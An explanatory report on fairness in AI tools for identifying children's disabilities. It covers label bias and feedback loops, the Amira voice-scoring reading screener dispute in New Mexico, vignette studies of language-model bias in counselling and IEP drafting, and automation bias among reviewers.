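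Leaving a feature out can also make matters worse, because some features help a team interpret scores correctly. Without data on which pupils are English learners, a model can't distinguish low reading scores caused by learning a new language from those caused by dyslexia.

The choice of training records matters as much as the choice of inputs. Elder and colleagues trained their model on white children and then applied it to Black children, and it predicted more disability among them in kindergarten than schools had recorded. A vendor could copy this approach to counter under-identification, but that would assume schools identify white children correctly. For intellectual disability, the same model predicted fewer Black children than schools had labelled.

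### Children nobody evaluated

A spreadsheet of eligibility decisions usually has two values, yes and no. The "no" covers both children whom a team examined for weeks and found ineligible and children whom no one ever suspected of having a disability, although the two cases provide very different evidence.

Suppose that in group B the school evaluated 50 children, found 40 eligible and correctly turned down 10. The other 950 children were never evaluated, and they include all 60 missed children. A company could train a model on these records in two ways, but neither would show which 60 children were missed. If it labels the 950 "not disabled," it trains the model to classify quiet, struggling children in group B as not disabled. If it uses only the 50 evaluated children, the model learns to sort children whom a teacher or parent had already noticed, but the school would use it on hundreds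 of children whom no one had noticed.

Labels are also missing for children who have not been identified yet. The Florida researchers followed the same children through elementary school, and the share of Black children with a label rose from 9.0% in kindergarten to about 15.7% in fourth grade. So at least 6 or 7 of every 100 gained a label after kindergarten. A model trained on kindergarten records would treat these children as examples of pupils who need no help. A company can reduce this error by using each child's label from several years later, but its newest training data will then be several years old.

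### When flags become the next labels

Once a school uses a model, the model's flags begin to affect the records. Suppose a model flags 100 children, 40 of whom have a disability. Evaluators who don't see the flags would find only those 40 eligible. If evaluators who do see the flags are persuaded to accept 20 of the others, the records will list 60 children as eligible. The vendor can then report a positive predictive value of 60%, though the true figure is 40%, and the next version of the model will train on 20 wrong labels that the flags caused.

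The opposite happens when children are missed. Suppose the district in the two-group example is short of psychologists and evaluates only the children the model flags. In group B, evaluators confirm 36 of the 40 flagged children and wrongly turn down four, and the company retrains the model on the new records. If each round loses another tenth, the district identifies about 32 children after the next round and 29 after the round after that, although 100 children in the group still have a disability. Every version of the model agrees closely with the latest records.

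A screener that measures reading directly can avoid this loop. Daniel wants English schools to give every child the same reading and maths checks because teachers relying on their own judgement miss quiet children. Such a test can flag a child whom a model trained on past records would ignore. The benefit depends on how the company set the cut score. If it chose the score that best matched past eligibility decisions, the screener will repeat the pattern in those decisions.

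Referrals from parents and teachers also interrupt the loop if the district keeps acting on them when the software hasn't flagged the child. Evaluating a few randomly chosen unflagged children, with their parents' consent, does too. In group B, the copying model leaves 960 children unflagged, 60 of whom have a disability, so 100 such evaluations would identify about six of those 60.

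## Do reading screeners that score children's speech treat all children alike?

A screener that tests reading directly need not repeat a school's past decisions, but it must measure every child's reading equally well. This is hard to guarantee when software scores a recording of the child's voice. Amira, the screener New Mexico adopted in 2025, is a useful case because its maker has published results for different groups of children, and the state's parents and lawmakers argued about it in the summer of 2026.

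### From a recording to a risk level

In the default first-grade test, a child names letters and their sounds, breaks words into sounds, repeats made-up words, and reads real words, nonsense words and a short passage aloud. A few tasks, such as spelling, need no speech. The software uses the combined results to rate the child's risk of reading difficulty, including dyslexia, as low, some or high, according to Amira Learning's *New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess & Amira Evaluar User Manual* (2026).

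A dictation program has to identify which of many thousands of words a person said. Amira's task is easier because it already has the text. If the word on the screen is "jam", the software only has to determine whether the recorded sounds are an acceptable reading of "jam". The company calls this reading error detection and denies that it is speech recognition, although its own advice to teachers uses the term "speech recognition". Having the text does help. General speech recognizers make more errors with African American English and non-native accents, partly because they force unfamiliar sounds into standard words.

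People still have to decide which pronunciations a screener should accept. Amira Learning reports in *Delivering Equity* (2026), a paper defending its software's fairness, that it trained the software on more than 100,000 hours of classroom recordings, half from schools where over 75% of pupils are students of color. Specialists also marked reading errors in a smaller set of recordings and were told to ignore a consistent accent or speech pattern.

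One of the company's examples is a Spanish-speaking child who pronounces the English "j" as "h" and so reads "jam" as "ham". A teacher who has heard him say "hump" for "jump" at recess will know that he read the word correctly. But a child who confuses the two letters would also say "ham", and the two recordings could sound the same. The company concedes that the software does not "completely discount accent and dialect" when they are indistinguishable from a reading error. Nonsense words are even harder to judge, since they have no meaning or surrounding sentence to help. Curriculum Associates, which makes a competing test, warns that a tool trained only on monolingual speech may flag normal features of bilingual speech as mistakes.

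Under the New Mexico manual, if the English test puts a Spanish-speaking English learner at high risk of dyslexia, the school should test the child again in Spanish. This could catch many false flags, but it doesn't help a child whom the English test missed. It also doesn't help a child who speaks Navajo at home, because Amira comes only in English and Spanish.

### Speech disorders and noisy rooms

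A six-year-old who says "wed" for "red" may still read well. Amira's manual offers the rule of thumb that if a teacher can understand the student, so can Amira. But Amira Learning's *Rescoring Passages in Amira for Students with Articulation Challenges*, a guide posted on an Oklahoma state website, admits that the software sometimes misscores these students and asks teachers to replay the passage and correct the score. Teachers will do that only when a score looks wrong, and a low score may not look wrong if the child is hard to understand.

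Children who cannot take a spoken test can use a version that needs only a keyboard. In kindergarten it covers vocabulary and awareness of sounds. According to the manual, this version leaves out key components and isn't strictly equivalent to the full test. It still produces a risk level, and a school could easily read a "low risk" result as if it came from the full test. A teacher can also give a paper version in English, one-to-one.

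Noise causes a different kind of error. If the software can't score a recording, the child's result reads "Under Review" for up to 72 hours while the company tries again, sometimes with a staff member listening. If that fails, the child retakes the test. A worse problem is a recording that loses a few words but doesn't trigger a review. In *Delivering Equity*, the company attributes most implausible scores to audio problems, incorrect student records or teachers not following the testing rules. One of its examples is an English learner whose headset microphone was in the wrong place, yet the manual calls headsets optional. Errors caused by noise are still unfair if some schools test children in more crowded rooms, because their pupils will get worse scores for the same reading.

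### The dispute in New Mexico

New Mexico schools must screen every first-grader for dyslexia with a state-approved tool, under the New Mexico Administrative Code's *Title 6 Primary and Secondary Education* (2020). Flagged children get extra structured reading instruction, and the school must tell their parents. The state had been using Istation, a keyboard test. Istation merged with Amira Learning in 2024, according to Ortiz (2026) in *AI in K-12 Education*, a brief for the legislature's education committee. The state then required the combined product for kindergarten through second grade, starting in the 2025–26 school year. Children took it three times a year, and those not yet proficient took it monthly. One sitting served as both a general reading test and the dyslexia screener, according to Amira Learning's *New Mexico Amira ISIP Assess User Manual* for that year.

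Ortiz could not tell how the education department had vetted the software, and found that the state seemed to have no formal way of checking whether it worked. Some teachers told the Albuquerque Journal that Amira scored inaccurately, especially when a child had a foreign accent or a speech disorder, according to Government Technology's *New Mexico Education Committee Recommends AI Oversight Body*. Nobody counted these cases, so we can't tell from them how common the errors are.

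The pushback that followed was mostly about privacy. On July 30, 2026, Santa Fe's superintendent announced that the district would pause Amira. Parents there feared that the company was using children's voices to train commercial products. *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* (Robbins, 2026) reports that Los Alamos paused it days later over security and accuracy, and switched to DIBELS, a reading test that a teacher gives. Albuquerque, the largest district, kept Amira. Its deputy superintendent described successes with the program, and its first- and second-graders had posted their highest reading scores since at least 2021. However, the state had changed the test that year, so the rise may not mean that the children read better.

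Willis (2026), in *LCPS says Amira recordings deleted as district questions assessment's future*, reports that in August Las Cruces Public Schools said it had written confirmation that earlier Amira recordings no longer existed, and that board members questioned the test's reliability. KUNM reports in *Amid parent backlash, APS keeps AI reading program with changes* (2026) that Albuquerque Public Schools promised to record less and delete more.

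Late that month, 35 state lawmakers from both parties wrote to the education secretary. They wanted schools to get parents' consent before collecting any data, though federal law does not generally require consent for screening. They also warned of "model drift", meaning that the software's behavior could change after the company trained it on children's recordings. According to *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools* (Romero, 2026), a department spokesperson replied that Amira is not a chatbot or generative AI and makes no decisions about teaching. Districts could now have recordings deleted daily, weekly or at the end of the year, or save none. By September 1, 18 of the state's 189 local districts and charter schools had chosen other tests, and the department was inviting proposals for future ones.

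*Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers* (Willis, 2026) reports that the company disputed the lawmakers' concerns about drift and data. But the company's own rescoring guide explains that it pools teachers' corrections and uses them to retrain the scoring models, so the lawmakers were right that the software changes. Retraining is meant to improve the software, and the company says it checks every new version's accuracy for each group. In November the department proposed a student privacy rule that would allow some AI training and leave existing vendor contracts unchanged (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*).

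The 18 departures are weak evidence about whether Amira treats children alike, because privacy concerns drove so much of the decision to leave. A district that saves no recordings protects children's privacy, but its teachers lose the simplest way to find out that the software misjudged a child's accent, which is to replay the recording. Deleting recordings after a few weeks instead would give teachers some time to check.

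### How often Amira and human scorers disagree

The most useful figures in *Delivering Equity* come from a spring 2026 study in seven schools in a Texas district. Human scorers marked 1,827 passages that children had read aloud, about 302,000 words, and the company compared their marks with Amira's. The company ran the study with the district, and the reviewer it describes as independent was its own chief AI scientist.

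| | Native English speakers | Speakers of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Passages read | 1,315 | 469 |
| Words scored the same way | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Median agreement per passage | 98.25% | 97.66% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Amira and the human scorers disagreed on 2.8% of words read by native speakers and 4.2% of words read by non-native speakers, a rate 50% higher. The company considers this difference within the noise of such studies but gives no margin of error. It also points out that two trained people scoring the same reading agree on only about 96% or 97% of words, so not every disagreement is the software's mistake.

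The average gap is tiny. On a 50-word passage, it is 1.4 disputed words for native speakers against 2.1 for non-native speakers. But some non-native speakers' passages must have had much lower agreement than the average, because half had agreement of 97.66% or better, yet agreement across all their words was only 95.8%. For example, if nine passages in ten agreed on 98% of words, the tenth would have to agree on only 76%. That would leave 12 words in dispute in a 50-word passage, easily enough to move a child across a cut score. The difference between the median and the overall figure is smaller for native speakers.

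The last row of the table corrects for a weakness of simple agreement. If children read 95% of words correctly, a useless program that accepted every word would agree with a human scorer 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The useless program would get a kappa of zero, and perfect agreement would get 1. Amira's 0.71 and 0.68 count as substantial agreement by the usual convention. If Amira and the humans marked about equally many errors, then, roughly, each marked only seven in ten of the errors that the other marked, in both groups. The non-native speakers would have made about 7 errors per 100 words and the native speakers about 5, so part of the gap, but not all of it, arises because the non-native speakers made more errors to disagree about. On the same assumption, Amira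 rejected about 2.3 of every 100 words that the human scorers accepted from non-native speakers, and about 1.5 of every 100 from native speakers.

The assumption matters because the company does not report which way the disagreements went. The software may have flagged too many non-native speakers if it was too strict with them, or missed some who needed help if it was too lenient.

A second set of results looks better for Amira. On recordings the company had held back from training, the software matched expert scorers on 95.1% of English learners' words, the same as for all children, and on 95.6% of African American children's words. The experts followed the company's marking rules, so the test measures how well the software learned those rules. The Texas study is closer to what happens in a school. The company also reports a correlation of 0.997 between Amira's and human scorers' counts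 of the words English learners read correctly per minute, but the correlation would be just as high if Amira gave every English learner five words too few.

### Consistent scores can be consistently wrong

Reliability, in this paper, mostly means that a child's answers on different parts of the test fit together. Amira's figures are 0.90 or higher in every group the company lists by race, sex, language and income, above the 0.80 it cites as the usual minimum for screening. This is good evidence that the scores are not random, but it does not rule out bias, because a program that marked down the same accent in every task would also be very consistent.

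The company's own results for first grade, the year when New Mexico requires dyslexia screening, illustrate the difference. English learners' scores had the highest reliability of any group in the comparison (0.96, against 0.93 for other pupils) but the lowest agreement with human scorers (0.91, against 0.94). Agreement was slightly higher for English learners than for other pupils in kindergarten and second grade, so there is no steady pattern against them, though the first-grade gap still needs explaining.

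The company also checked its questions for differential item functioning (DIF) and found it in at most 5% of them. Because DIF analysis matches children by their overall ability as measured by the test itself, it can miss an error that affects most of the spoken tasks. The detailed results compare boys with girls, Black with white children and Hispanic with white children, but not English learners with other pupils. The tables by race have no separate row for Native American children, although New Mexico's schools have many.

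### Why fewer flags could be good or bad news

The company also cites New Mexico's switch from a keyboard test to Amira. The share of English learners who scored below the 20th percentile at mid-year, and so counted as struggling readers, fell from 54% to 40%. The share of other pupils fell from 29% to 24%. The company argues that if the software were marking children down for their accents, the share of English learners flagged should have risen.

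The fall does make a large bias against accents less likely. But nobody knows which flags were correct under either test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 English learners have a reading disability. The last two columns show two ways of getting from 540 flags to 400:

| | Old test | Amira, if it is fairer | Amira, if it misses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 540 | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged, with a disability | 90 | 90 | 60 |
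| Flagged, without one | 450 | 310 | 340 |
| Missed | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Both versions spare many children a false alarm, but in the last column four times as many disabled children go without help. To tell the two versions apart, someone would have to independently evaluate a sample of flagged and unflagged children and calculate the screener's sensitivity and specificity for English learners. *Delivering Equity* reports neither figure for any group.

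Casap relies on a similar drop. The state reported that Amira flagged 16.7% of first-graders for signs of dyslexia, compared with 45% under the previous test, and he notes that the new figure is in line with national estimates. The company says it set its flag rate of 15% to 17% to match an estimate of how common dyslexia is. That isn't a good target for a screener, because when a tool flags exactly as many children as have the condition, every wrong flag means a missed child. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 first-graders have dyslexia and the tool flags 160. If 96 of those flags are correct, it has missed the other 64 dyslexic children. A screener normally has to flag more children than have the condition to find most of those who have it.

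The year-to-year comparison has other problems. The company's figures cover 79,851 pupils in the first year and 59,075 in the second, about a quarter fewer. If weak readers among the English learners were more likely to be missing from the second set, the English learners' results would have improved without any change in fairness. The company also says the gap in proficiency rates between English learners and other pupils narrowed in every grade, which is true if the gap is measured as a ratio. In kindergarten, the rate for English learners rose from 33% to 41% of the rate for other pupils, but the difference between the two rates widened from 21.0 to 23.6 percentage points. Kindergarten is one of the two grades where the company expected any bias in voice scoring to show most clearly.

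The company claims in its summary that seven analyses have disproved the idea that Amira is biased, but the evidence better supports a more cautious statement later in the same paper. There the company accepts that the New Mexico comparison does not prove that the voice scoring is free of bias, and says that work such as an analysis of errors by accent is still under way.

### Teachers make errors too

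A district that drops Amira still has to screen its first-graders, and the alternatives have weaknesses too. *Reading & Literacy Report Roundup* (Manzo, 2006) describes a study in which Ball State University researchers found that tests of basic reading skills gave inconsistent results because teachers differed in their pace and delivery. The researchers recommended giving the tests by computer with prerecorded voices. A teacher can also misjudge an unfamiliar accent, or score a child generously because she knows he tries hard. According to APM Reports, San Francisco defended a reading test called the BAS for years before conceding that it was too often inaccurate. APM Reports interviewed a mother whose son's reading difficulties the test had missed.

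DIBELS, the test Los Alamos chose, may have less published evidence of fairness than Amira. Amira Learning says the DIBELS publisher's submission to California showed a reliability of 0.70 for Hispanic kindergartners, below the usual minimum, though the figure was about 0.9 in first and second grade. It also says the submission gave no reliability figures for English learners. Amira Learning is a competitor and chose which comparisons to make, but a district can check its claims by asking the DIBELS publisher for the missing figures.

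Until 2018, teachers in Texas rated the spoken English of pupils who were learning the language. The state then moved this speaking test online and had software score it, hoping for more reliable results. In The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English* (2024), educators blamed the new test for the low scores that followed. They may be right, or teachers may have scored too generously before. In New Mexico, scores rose after the state introduced voice scoring, but neither state's results show whether the old or new scores were more accurate.

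A teacher who misjudges an accent affects the children in her class, and the next year's teacher may judge them better. If Amira makes the same error, it can repeat it in every school that uses it and again at the next test. But once someone finds a software error, the company can correct it everywhere at once, while a state would have to retrain thousands of teachers one by one. For now, a first-grade teacher can do the most useful check herself by having any child whose score surprises her read a page aloud before she accepts the result, even if the software did not flag the child.

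## Do language models judge identical children alike, and do reviewers catch it when they do not?

When a language model reads a child's file and suggests a learning disability, there is no quick way to check the suggestion, the way a teacher can recheck a reading score by asking the child to read the page again. Researchers therefore test these models by describing the same child more than once and changing only details of the child's identity.

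### Changing one detail

In a counterfactual vignette, a researcher writes a short case description, changes a single detail such as the child's race, and compares the answers. If a model keeps recommending an evaluation for a struggling white third-grader and tutoring for an otherwise identical Black one, only the changed word can explain the difference. School records never allow such a controlled comparison, because two real children always differ in ways that nobody wrote down. Since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, the researcher needs many repetitions. A control description with no stated identity also helps show which group's answers changed.

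A difference doesn't always mean the model is biased, because some details ought to matter. Education Week gives examples of AI feedback on student writing that changed with the student's stated background. The feedback corrected an English learner's spelling and capital letters, and advised a student with learning disabilities to split a long sentence in two. Some of that may be sensible teaching, but a change in race alone would not justify a different response.

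A model that gives the same answer for two identical children can still be wrong about both. Real files also contain proxies for race that a vignette leaves out, such as the way a child talks in a quoted remark. A model that behaves well when a vignette says a child is Black may behave worse when it has to infer race. *Leveraging ChatGPT in K-12 School Discipline* (2025) adds that vignettes can oversimplify real situations and that people may give the answers they think sound acceptable.

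### Six models and 243,000 answers

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest experiment of this kind on school decisions. The researchers told six models to act as a school counselor with 15 years of experience and pick one of four answers. The 900 case descriptions covered ten kinds of decision, such as course placement, at nine levels of detail, ranging from only the student's identity to grades, attendance and discipline records.

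Each description appeared 15 times. One version said only "a student", and the other 14 named an identity: eight combinations of race and gender, four levels of income or class, and two immigrant or first-generation backgrounds. With three questions for each version, that makes 40,500 answers per model and 243,000 in all. The researchers scored the answers from 1 to 4 and defined bias as

bias = average score for the identity − average score for "a student"

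The average size of this difference was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures such as grades and attendance. A difference of 0.19 would result if the label moved 19 of every 100 answers by one step on the scale. Even a perfectly fair model would show some differences by chance, and averaging their sizes keeps them from canceling out, so part of the 0.07 is probably noise.

The widest gaps were between rich and poor students. When a model had no other information about a student and judged plans for life after graduation, "low-income" lowered the score by 0.59 and "affluent" raised it by 0.39. Naming a student's race lowered some scores and raised others. Hispanic boys scored 0.28 below the control for gifted programs, and Black girls scored 0.37 above it for college. When the description was vague and unflattering, nearly every named group scored higher than plain "a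 student". In the main analysis, 111 of 756 comparisons (about 15%) were statistically significant.

The models also differed from one another. For GPT-5.2, 13 of the 14 identities made no significant difference on average. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest differences by class. Concrete data barely helped DeepSeek Reasoner, whose scores for the named groups stayed 0.29 above the control on average even when it was given ordinary grades and attendance figures. A district can't assume that a fair result for one model applies to another.

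None of the ten decisions was about eligibility for special education, and none of the identities was a disability. The closest decisions were about academic support and behavioral concerns. The main analysis excluded both, along with attendance and discipline, because answers to the three questions about each did not agree well enough to average. Adamczyk and colleagues analyzed those questions one by one. One of them, whether the student's trouble comes from lack of effort or from outside circumstances, is close to what an eligibility team has to ask.

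Concrete data did not shrink the difference in whether the models blamed effort or circumstances. With vague praise, they blamed effort more for immigrant students than for the control, by 0.25. With average grades and attendance, they blamed circumstances more, by 0.30. Economic disadvantage is one of the causes that rule out a learning disability, so a model that readily attributes an immigrant child's low grades to circumstances could lead the team to miss a real disability.

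Evaluation files usually contain plenty of test scores, so the 0.07 is a better guide than the 0.19 for a learning disability. Files for a suspected emotional disturbance often depend more on adults' descriptions of behavior, which are vaguer evidence.

### Speech services and third-grade plans

Few experiments test eligibility decisions themselves. Gleeson and colleagues, the Binghamton undergraduates, described a child whose speech had features of African American English and asked ChatGPT whether the child should get speech services. They varied race, sex and family income or class across 500 versions. ChatGPT was more likely to recommend services for children of certain races and class backgrounds, and it made assumptions about how the child had learned language and what speech they had heard.

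African American English is a dialect and not a speech disorder, so a child shouldn't qualify just for speaking it. The result is therefore worrying, but it is harder to interpret than it looks, because features that are ordinary when everyone at home speaks the dialect might be a sign of a problem when nobody around the child does. ChatGPT may have used race to guess whether the family spoke it, whereas a speech pathologist would ask them. The students presented the work as a poster, and their abstract doesn't say which groups ChatGPT favored or by how much, so it is more useful as a reason for a larger study than as a measurement.

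Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, reports results for a commercial product that drafts the plan written after a child is found eligible. In July 2024 Hardy used the IEP Assistant in Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI helper for teachers, to write plans for a child in a third-grade math class who was "struggling in class" and "good at sports". The inputs differed only in whether the child was Black, Hispanic or white, apart from stray spaces that Hardy added to make the software produce a new plan each time. Hardy removed duplicates and a few plans for the wrong grade and subject, then coded what each of the remaining 69 recommended.

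| Recommended in the plan | Black (25 plans) | Hispanic (23) | White (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-group or one-to-one teaching | 28% | 43% | 81% |
| Tutoring by someone other than the teacher | 4% | 0% | 29% |
| Short-term behavior goals | 68% | 61% | 24% |
| Timers to keep the student on task | 48% | 4% | 10% |
| Consistent routines | 60% | 30% | 5% |

The white child mostly got more math teaching and the Black child mostly got more management of behavior, though the inputs included nothing about behavior. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 16 recommendations that appeared in some plans but not all, 11 differed among the groups at the usual 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance.

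Hardy deliberately made the experiment hard on the software by typing the child's race into the box meant for the disability, which left the software with no disability to plan for and almost no other information. Adamczyk's team found the most bias under those conditions. The product is also more than two years old. Still, a busy teacher might well type four short phrases. If a model drafting an evaluation report had the same bias, it would describe one child's trouble as math and another's as conduct, and those descriptions point toward different disability categories.

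### How people answer the same questions

Psychologists and teachers also have biases, which researchers have tested with vignettes. In *Identifying Racial and Socioeconomic Biases in New Jersey Special Education Eligibility* (2023), members of school evaluation teams read four invented cases that differed only in race or socioeconomic status. They were more likely to find Black children from high- and middle-status families ineligible than white children of the same status, and more likely to find poor white children ineligible than well-off white children. The researchers call the overall effect of race significant, but its p-value was 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence was stronger within the high and middle status levels, where each comparison had a p-value of 0.008.

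The New Jersey result agrees with the Florida finding that schools under-identify Black children overall. Similarly, New York University research found that teachers were more likely to see academic shortfalls as disabilities in white students than in students of color with the same deficits, according to Chalkbeat's *When is a student 'gifted' or 'disabled'?* (2016).

Golson, Bera and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Gender Bias in School Psychologists’ Special Education Classification Considerations*, asked 229 school psychologists how likely a student was to qualify under various categories. The effect of race depended on the student's gender, the category and the psychologist's confidence, so there is no single figure for school psychologists' bias to compare with a model's 0.07 or 0.19.

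Sadeh (2016), in *School Psychologists’ Decision Making in Evaluations for Emotional Disturbance*, found no significant effect of race among 60 psychologists who read about a fifth-grade boy with behavior problems. With only about 30 people reading each version, the experiment had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points. When the psychologists read the file with ambiguous data, they split about evenly on whether the boy qualified, whatever his race, and most were at least moderately confident in their answer.

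On social class, Adamczyk's models mostly reproduced the bias researchers have found in teachers, with lower expectations for poorer students. But teachers tend to underestimate Black students' prospects for college, while the models rated some Black students above the control. The least biased model might well reduce bias if it replaced a teacher's guess. However, the studies of teachers and models used different cases, questions and scales, so their results can't be compared directly. A fair comparison would give the same files to psychologists alone, to a model alone, and to psychologists using the model.

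A model looks most attractive for Sadeh's ambiguous file. If it gave the same answer to the same file every time, a boy's eligibility would no longer depend on who happened to evaluate him. But as with a reading screener, a model could be consistent and still be wrong.

### Does the reviewer catch it?

Vendors respond to these worries by saying that a professional reviews everything. Whether this review helps depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a psychologist follows the software's wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the software did not prompt her, for example when a screener has not flagged a child.

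Most of the good experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors are on doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice if they wished. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors caused the whole difference, they lowered scores on the three affected cases by about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so making it optional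 did not protect them.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Real software may be wrong less often, but rarer errors could be even harder to catch because reviewers have less reason to look for them.

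Studies in settings closer to schools also suggest that reviewers miss many AI errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosing autism in children were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident when using the software, whether or not it was right. Some of the gap in accuracy may be because the software failed on cases that were hard for everybody. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people judged tutoring decisions with the help of AI suggestions. When the AI's label was wrong, 66% of the tutors' answers were also wrong, compared with 75.5% of the lay people's. Participants who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer of these errors.

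Reviewers sometimes challenge AI output. Teachers who tried an AI grading platform in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) did not treat its output as final, and they stepped in when its comments and grades did not match. Reviewers would not have that visible clue when a suggestion is wrong but consistent.

Advice can also do more good than harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answers with sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer about 65% of the time.

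Whether they resisted the wrong answer depended on the citations. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no cited source seemed to support the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. It matters for evaluation reports because a model that drafts one will quote the child's own scores, which may all be accurate even when the conclusion is wrong.

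### How a tool's bias gets past a careful reviewer

Suppose a psychologist working alone is right about 80 of every 100 children in each of two groups. She starts using a tool that is right about 90 of 100 in group A and 70 of 100 in group B. Suppose also that her mistakes and the tool's are unrelated, and that she responds to it as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment did, accepting 64% of its correct suggestions when she is wrong and giving up 35% of her own correct answers when it is wrong.

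| Per 100 children | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist alone: right | 80 | 80 |
| Tool alone: right | 90 | 70 |
| Her mistakes that the tool corrects | 12 | 9 |
| Her right answers that the tool overturns | 3 | 8 |
| Psychologist with the tool: right | 89 | 81 |

Her review reduces the tool's gap from 20 points to 8, but there was no gap before she began using it. Accuracy is higher in both groups, so a district that checked only whether the tool helped would be satisfied.

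She would have trouble noticing the gap because she reviews one child at a time. Any one of Hardy's plans for the Black child looks reasonable on its own, since plenty of third-graders benefit from routines and short-term goals. The problem is visible only next to the plans for 21 white children. The study of ChatGPT and school discipline illustrates the same difficulty. Four experienced educators rated the chatbot's recommendations, and the averages for the ten vignettes ran from 4.2 to 4.8 out of 5. But when the researchers compared the answers across races, they found some pronounced disparities.

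A psychologist can't reliably detect such a difference by remembering past cases. Suppose she completes 70 evaluations a year, half of them in each of two groups, and her software suggests a learning disability for 60% of one group and 50% of the other. She would need about 385 children in each group, or 11 years of evaluations, to have a good chance of distinguishing that gap from luck. She would also have to know that the two groups had the same needs, which Hardy knew because the children were invented.

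### The team has to decide for itself

The eligibility team is a second layer of review, but it protects a child only if it makes some of the decision itself. A California case that did not involve AI shows what can happen when there is no evidence that the team did so.

A 17-year-old in San Diego with diabetes already had accommodations under a 504 plan, and her parents asked the district to evaluate her. The school psychologist tested her and wrote in the report that she was not eligible. A mental health clinician later recommended against school mental health services. The team met after each report and found her ineligible. When her parents asked for an independent evaluation, the district requested a hearing to defend its assessments and its decision. The California Office of Administrative Hearings issued its decision, *San Diego Unified School District v. Parent on Behalf of Student*,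 in August 2015.

The judge, Chris Butchko, found that the assessments were sound. Qualified people had used valid tests, and the district owed the family no independent evaluation at public expense. But he refused to rule that the district had properly found the girl ineligible, even though her family did not appear at the hearing. He wrote that the statute gives the duty of deciding eligibility to "the IEP team, not the assessor".

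Butchko looked for signs that the team had done so and found few. In its eight-line summary of the first meeting, the team wrote that the girl had no processing deficits, then mentioned test results consistent with an auditory processing deficit, and nobody explained the contradiction. For the category that covers diabetes, the team had relied on her meeting grade-level standards and having no "severe academic discrepancy", neither of which is part of the legal test. The record of the second meeting didn't mention emotional disturbance, which the district was asking him to rule out. Three of the district's people had attended that meeting, but none testified about what the team discussed. He concluded that the team was as likely to have "uncritically adopted" the psychologist's recommendation as to have weighed the case properly.

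The ruling has limits. The district had to prove its case, so it would have lost even if the evidence were evenly balanced. Butchko also made clear that he was not finding the girl eligible. Another hearing officer might accept less evidence.

But his reasoning carries over easily to software. In San Diego, a trained psychologist had at least met the girl, tested her and watched her in class before the team adopted her conclusion. If a psychologist only accepts a model's category and the team then adopts it, there have been two reviews on paper, but nobody may have weighed the evidence. Butchko noticed a wrong legal standard, an unexplained contradiction and an omitted category, all errors that a language model could easily put in a fluent draft. A team that read the scores and asked about each category would have a fair chance of catching them, but would be less likely to catch a biased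 suggestion, since its members too see only one child.

### Reviews that work better

If the psychologist writes down her own conclusion before she sees the software's, she leaves a record of it. When her notes record "no disability" and the final report lists "emotional disturbance", the team can ask what changed her mind. The evidence that answering first is enough to make her more accurate is weak. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment answered first and still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses both as a first opinion and as a second one.

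It should be as easy to reject a suggestion as to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. Report-writing software should not insert a category with one click and then make the psychologist rewrite three paragraphs to remove it. If the software offers a category at all, it could leave the field blank until she has entered her reasons.

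Time pressure can also affect how reviewers respond to AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumor cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, a decision much like applying a cut score. Across 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from a correct answer to a wrong one. Time pressure made such errors larger but not more frequent. A district that uses AI to give each psychologist more cases may therefore weaken the review it relies on to make the AI safe.

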